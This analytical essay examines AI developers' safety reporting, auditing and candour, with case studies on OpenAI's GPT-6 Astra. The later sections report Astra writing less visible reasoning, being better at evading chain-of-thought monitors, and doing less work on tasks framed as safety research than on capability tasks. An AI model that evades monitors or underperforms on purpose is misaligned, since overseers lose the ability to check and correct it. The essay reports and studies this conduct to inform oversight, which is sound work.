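A more capable model can raise revenue and shrink a safety margin at the same time. Anthropic's unaudited revenue was 47% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Over roughly the same period, the company moved from saying that AI had not doubled the speed of its research to warning that it might soon reach its threshold for acceleration.

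*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions for reaching this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect a rate of capability improvement twice that of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research. The second condition doesn't require AI to have doubled the pace by itself. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up, which supports Cotra's view that Anthropic has already reached the threshold. The evidence isn't conclusive, because METR compared the pace with that of a year earlier, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

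Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. On the day the shares began trading, the market valued the company at around $2 trillion, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also said the money strengthened Anthropic's resolve to do the right thing. That may well be true, since a rich company can more easily afford to delay a model, but neither the share price nor the revenue shows whether it is.

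Some revenue may be a sign of danger. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On the nine-month total, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers probably include other AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers. Payments from these developers count as revenue just as a hospital's do, though the resulting models might have Claude's skills without its safeguards.

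Safety spending at least concerns safety work, but it measures effort, and a company can spend a lot with little result. Anthropic, for example, had already paid for the filters that it failed to run on its contractors' exchanges. Turning them on would probably have cost far less than developing them, and would have done more to reduce the risk than a large research project on some other danger.

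Spending figures also depend on labels and prices. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, but the reported breakdown doesn't separate out safety. If it did, OpenAI would have to decide whether teaching a model to follow instructions was safety work or product development, and it could double its safety budget by relabeling such work. Higher prices would also raise spending without improving safety. Anthropic says computing bought under short-term commitments costs it significantly more than computing under multi-year ones, so it would spend more to run the same safety tests on short-term computing.

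Safety spending is more useful for spotting neglect than for judging success, since a large budget doesn't show that the work succeeded. A developer that releases five major models and spends nothing on outside testing has neglected part of its safety work, and an auditor can confirm the lack of spending from its payments.

Expressing the danger in dollars does not help much, because the range of estimates stays just as wide. Suppose an AI-enabled pandemic would cost $1 trillion. The expected damage is $20 billion if its probability is 1 in 50 per decade, and $50 million if the probability is 1 in 20,000. These probabilities are the ends of the range that thezvi drew from Anthropic's August report.

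### Defining general intelligence in dollars

OpenAI and Microsoft once had to decide how to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the definition changed.

OpenAI's charter uses a vague capability measure, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had used a financial measure instead. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

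The profit figure is a less precise measure of general AI than it appears. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow product, such as an advertising system, while a developer of general AI might make nothing if rivals gave similar systems away. The reported wording also referred to the ability to generate profits, so the companies could have argued about forecasts long before OpenAI earned the money. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 does not directly show what its systems could earn in future.

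In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, according to Microsoft (2025). The agreement also set compute thresholds for models Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology before anyone declared AGI. A panel could at least consider what a system does instead of what it earns. But its members would have had to agree on what counts as "most" economically valuable work, knowing that large payments depended on their answer.

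The latest terms, announced in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), now give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Willison both take this to mean that the AGI condition has gone.

The companies replaced a profit target and then a panel with a date and a cap, which are much harder to dispute. That works for dividing money. A safety regulator can't do the same, because rules that apply only from 2030 would miss a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability in 2027.

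### What AI auditors can borrow from accounting

Financial auditing's rules on independence can be applied to AI audits immediately, because they concern the auditor, not the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor.

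AI audits can also use evidence trails, as financial audits do. A financial auditor can trace a revenue figure back to a contract, an invoice and a payment. An AI auditor could trace a risk rating back to a score, the logs of each run, and the exact model version and settings. Such a check doesn't require agreement on how much risk is acceptable. For example, an auditor who did this for Anthropic's staff survey would have found the missing answer.

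Companies also restate their accounts, which means correcting published figures that turn out to be materially wrong. Accountants correct the old accounts if the company overlooked information it had at the time, which counts as an error, but if the information is new, they change the estimate from then on. Anthropic discovered that contractors had been using its models without filters. This is like an error, because the filters were already off when it published the February rating. A new prompting method is more like a change in an estimate. A safety report that changes an estimate should also state what the old margin would have been under the new one, since people may have used the model for months relying on the earlier figure.

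The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has approved the shares or passed judgement on the document's accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. A similar rule is worth adopting for AI safety reporting because it could stop a developer from presenting a week of outside testing as approval of its model.

Expiry dates need more adaptation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For example, a finding that assumes a model has no internet access would lapse when the developer provides it, even if that is the day after publication.

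The same paper proposes a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body could start by checking whether auditors had kept their evidence and declared their conflicts of interest. It could not yet judge whether their conclusions about a model were right, because that requires a standard for measuring capability. The standard would have to set a minimum effort for elicitation, a rule for how to count cheating, and the size of error that matters near each threshold.

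Without shared rules for measuring capabilities, an auditor can't give the equivalent of a financial auditor's clean opinion, which states that accounts are fairly presented under a named set of rules. Investors and regulators also can't safely compare two developers' margins on capability tests, since a 20-point margin on one company's test may be smaller than a 10-point margin on another's.

A financial auditor must also warn readers if there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for the next year. An AI auditor could give a similar warning when a safety margin looked likely to run out before the next report. Suppose a developer that reports every six months has a margin of 20 points, and its models gain four points a month. The margin would run out after five months, a month before the next report. To predict this, the auditor would need a scale on which four points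 meant the same in the fifth month as in the first. Developers often replace a test once their models have nearly mastered it, and scores on the new test start at a different level.

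## Whether outside scrutiny has made safety reports more candid

A developer is candid if it reports most of the bad news it has. Suppose a developer knows of 10 problems with its model and reports 5. A year later, it knows of 40 problems with a more capable model and reports 12. The second report contains more bad news, but the developer is now reporting 30% of what it knows instead of 50%. Outsiders can rarely calculate this share because they don't know how many problems the developer has found, so they rely on indirect signs of candor, which can have other causes.

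| Sign of candour | Other possible causes |
|---|---|
| A fuller report | A more capable model needs more tests, or a rival has published more |
| An admission that harms the developer | An incident or a journalist has already made the problem public |
| A corrected error | The developer's own staff found it |
| A changed decision | An incident forced the change, or rivals made the same one |

The evidence that outsiders influence developers is strongest when an outsider raises a specific point and the developer then acts on it. Examples include Anthropic's revisions after METR's reviews and the 2024 edition of a transparency index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities.

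### What the Stanford index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100, with one point for each question on which they disclose enough information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen almost to its 2023 level after a large rise in 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
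| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Source of information | Researchers searched public documents | Companies submitted reports | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the researchers requesting a report from each company instead of relying on what it had already published. Companies made new information public on 16.6 of the 100 questions on average. Some of it was easy to disclose. For example, several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. But others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. This is good evidence that a specific request from outsiders can lead companies to disclose more, at least in the short term.

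The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed which companies they scored, how they gathered information and what they asked. The change in companies explains only part of the fall. xAI, which was new to the index, and Midjourney each scored 14, but leaving both out would raise the 2025 average only to about 45.5.

The way the researchers gathered information may have affected some companies' scores more than others. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, and Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, when their scores fell by 5 and 37 points. However, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years, and their scores still fell by 2, 6, 29 and 14 points, an average of about 13.

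The average score fell 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers also changed the questions. They merged some, made others more demanding and added new ones, so a company could have disclosed the same information in both years and still lost points. The clearest evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped answering a question they had answered before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Some companies therefore became less open, but nobody can tell from the averages how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

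The index is also a weak guide to candour about safety. Only ten of the 2025 questions come under risks and mitigations, and a company gets as much credit for disclosing the water it used in training as for disclosing its risk thresholds. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which readers need to know to judge whether leaked answers inflated a score.

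Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, publishing a ranking may discourage the worst secrecy without making the leading developers much more open.

### Why compliance is not the same as candour

Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the index than those that had not. The difference came mostly from questions about how people may use a model, not its risks. It is also weak evidence of the code's effect, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The researchers finalised their scores before October 2025, within about three months of the code's publication.

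California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. In a Carnegie Endowment report published ten months after the law took effect, Singer, Ziosi and others treat several basic questions as unsettled in California, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also argue that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

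Counting how many developers comply is a poor measure of candor if officials accept short frameworks with vague thresholds, because a developer can then comply fully while telling readers very little. A year without fines would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that developers were honest or that officials lacked the information to catch dishonesty. A better test would compare what a developer told the state in confidence with what it told the public, but only officials have both texts.

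### OpenAI's admission that Astra is harder to monitor

A developer can use one model to monitor another's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well the monitor can detect what the other model is doing.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The statement was the fifth of seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so readers did not have to search a long technical document for it.

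OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the measurement. Astra performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with the correct one. The main score, called g-mean², combines the share of real cases the monitor detects with the share of innocent cases it clears. In its basic form it is the product of the two:

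g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything detects every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 0.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
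| Actions only | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions | Lower at most lengths |

Astra scored lower mostly because it wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. OpenAI also declined to take credit for some of the better results. In one test, monitors caught Astra more easily from its actions because it hid confidential figures in more obvious places than Sol did. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was no less prone to hiding them.

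AISI checked part of this from outside. It found that Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on maths problems solved without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although leaked answers may have inflated Astra's figure. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with these abilities could more easily keep its plans out of its written reasoning. But AISI did not test whether Astra actually evaded monitors, and made no claim about its overall monitorability. AISI's results are consistent with OpenAI's admission but do not confirm OpenAI's scores.

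### What might have prompted the admission

OpenAI had committed to reporting monitorability results while those results were good. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* then introduced tests for it. OpenAI released data and code, and added results to the system cards of several older models.

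OpenAI later began reporting controllability, a model's ability to change its written reasoning on request. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning is less able to hide a plan. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model with a published score. OpenAI called the low scores it had found good news.

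By the time of Astra's release, outsiders therefore knew that OpenAI measured monitorability and would probably have a result for the new model. Under the theory of disclosure described earlier, omitting that result would have suggested that it was bad. Publishing early can thus make it harder to conceal results later, even without an auditor.

Journalists also scrutinised Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported before the launch that a new technique would make the model reveal less of its thinking. The same day, OpenAI said in a blog post that it would deploy Astra with "additional chain-of-thought monitoring", which Gizmodo criticised as vague. The system card was much more direct. According to The Next Web, the EU code requires developers to report on monitorability to the AI Office, so OpenAI may have expected to disclose the decline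 to a regulator anyway.

Press attention, the EU code and OpenAI's own earlier practice would all have led to the same admission. The order of events doesn't show which of them mattered, or whether OpenAI would have been as open without outside pressure. The question is harder to answer because Pachocki, one of the people who asked developers to report monitorability, was a senior employee of OpenAI.

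OpenAI released Astra despite the admission, arguing that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions and that this mattered more than the loss of monitorability. It also said it would not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models were aligned, but it gave no figure for the limit. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI released that model too, and readers couldn't tell how close it was to the limit.

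OpenAI has some control over monitorability. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, an OpenAI study attributes the decline in written reasoning partly to model design, training methods and efforts to save computing power. OpenAI had earlier found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to run. A fully candid report would therefore include how much monitorability the developer could have kept and how much computing power that would have required.

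### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how its models had improved since GPT-3.5. The measure, log-perplexity, shows how much probability a model gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next in a text:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and n is the number of tokens. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04. A lower figure means better predictions.

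OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives approximate figures for several models, measured on OpenAI's internal code. The last column below converts them to a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
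| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These figures show rising capability, which is not the same as declining safety. Alongside them, Pachocki admitted that he expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as log-perplexity approaches 0.70, and models to become more aware of when they are in tests or training. He proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain level until they can understand and monitor their models better.

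Publishing the figures had a drawback, since rivals learned how far OpenAI had progressed. But it also advertised that progress, and people immediately compared OpenAI's openness favourably with Anthropic's. METR had published its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's pace earlier the same month, which gave OpenAI a chance to look more open than its rival. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the figures to the White House accord. Any of these factors could have influenced the decision to publish, and nobody has produced evidence that an outsider asked for the figures.

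According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft ran its own MAI-2 Base model on the same data, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This is a partial check. It shows that another company can use the measure, but it doesn't verify the results OpenAI reported for its own models, and most companies don't have access to OpenAI's code.

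Even with accurate figures, a limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of the progress OpenAI's models made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi notes that log-perplexity barely changed over those almost three years, although the models improved greatly through later stages of training and longer reasoning. There was also little test data, and the researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of the measurement.

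### Signs that reports are becoming more guarded

Scrutiny could also make developers say less, because reviewers, regulators and courts can challenge any specific statement. Anthropic may be an example. After OpenAI published its perplexity figures, several people called on Anthropic to do the same. thezvi infers that securities law might make this difficult, because Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December following its share sale, and investors could ask why it had left the figures out of its prospectus. If Anthropic publishes the figures once the period ends, that would support his inference.

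Lawsuits may have a similar effect on disclosures about training data, one of the subjects on which Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A company facing such claims has a reason not to list its sources, but it also has a commercial reason, since the list would help rivals. So the secrecy alone doesn't show that lawsuits caused it.

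Developers can also make reports less informative by dropping tests. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to take control of a model, because recent models had saturated them. It handled its tests of biological design better. It retired two and added three, but reported results from the old ones a final time, so readers could compare Astra with earlier models.

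OpenAI revised the same card several times after publication. It corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which had come from a misconfigured test, and added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable. It also removed a comparison chart that it thought was confusing. The card lists these changes by date, which is a good sign, because a developer that wanted to hide its mistakes could have replaced the text without comment. OpenAI did not say whether outsiders had prompted any of the changes.

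A report can also be candid but late. On 20 August, two weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI found signs that the model was quietly doing less work than it could on safety research. It published a study of the problem on 4 November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. OpenAI had given Astra pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names and descriptions, so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on capabilities. Astra completed 10% of the scored items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Sol showed almost no difference.

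OpenAI's researchers had noticed the problem when projects stalled. AISI had tested Astra on simulated safety research before its release and found no sabotage when it did not prompt the model to misbehave. These findings may be compatible, because OpenAI thinks the most likely cause is excessive caution and found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing the research. Still, the admission was damaging, and it seems to have begun with insiders. The eleven-week delay could have been needed for careful experiments, but a short warning at release would have helped people about to use Astra for safety work.

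### How to test the effect of scrutiny

None of these examples includes a comparable developer that faced no scrutiny. The new state laws won't easily provide one, because the leading developers operate in all three states. Researchers could compare companies just above and below the $500 million revenue threshold, but there may be only a few near it. They could also compare reports from before and after Illinois's audits begin in 2028, but the models will also have changed.

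A better test would randomly vary which parts of a report outsiders check, much as the Gujarat experiment randomly assigned plants to different audit systems. Before a developer drafts its report, an assessor could list the factual claims the report has to make and tell the developer which half, chosen at random, outsiders will check. After publication, a separate team would check all of the claims without having warned the developer. If the developer made fewer errors in the half it expected outsiders to check, scrutiny would be the likely reason, because the incidents, rivals and model would be the same for both halves.

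One report would probably not contain enough claims. With 20 claims in each half, error rates of 10% and 20% would mean two errors against four, which could easily be chance. With 200 in each half, they would mean 20 against 40, which would be hard to dismiss. The assessor would have to collect claims from several reports, and write the list itself so that the developer couldn't avoid a check by making its claims vaguer. Even then, the experiment would measure accuracy better than candour, since a developer could answer every listed question correctly and leave out a problem nobody had thought to ask about.
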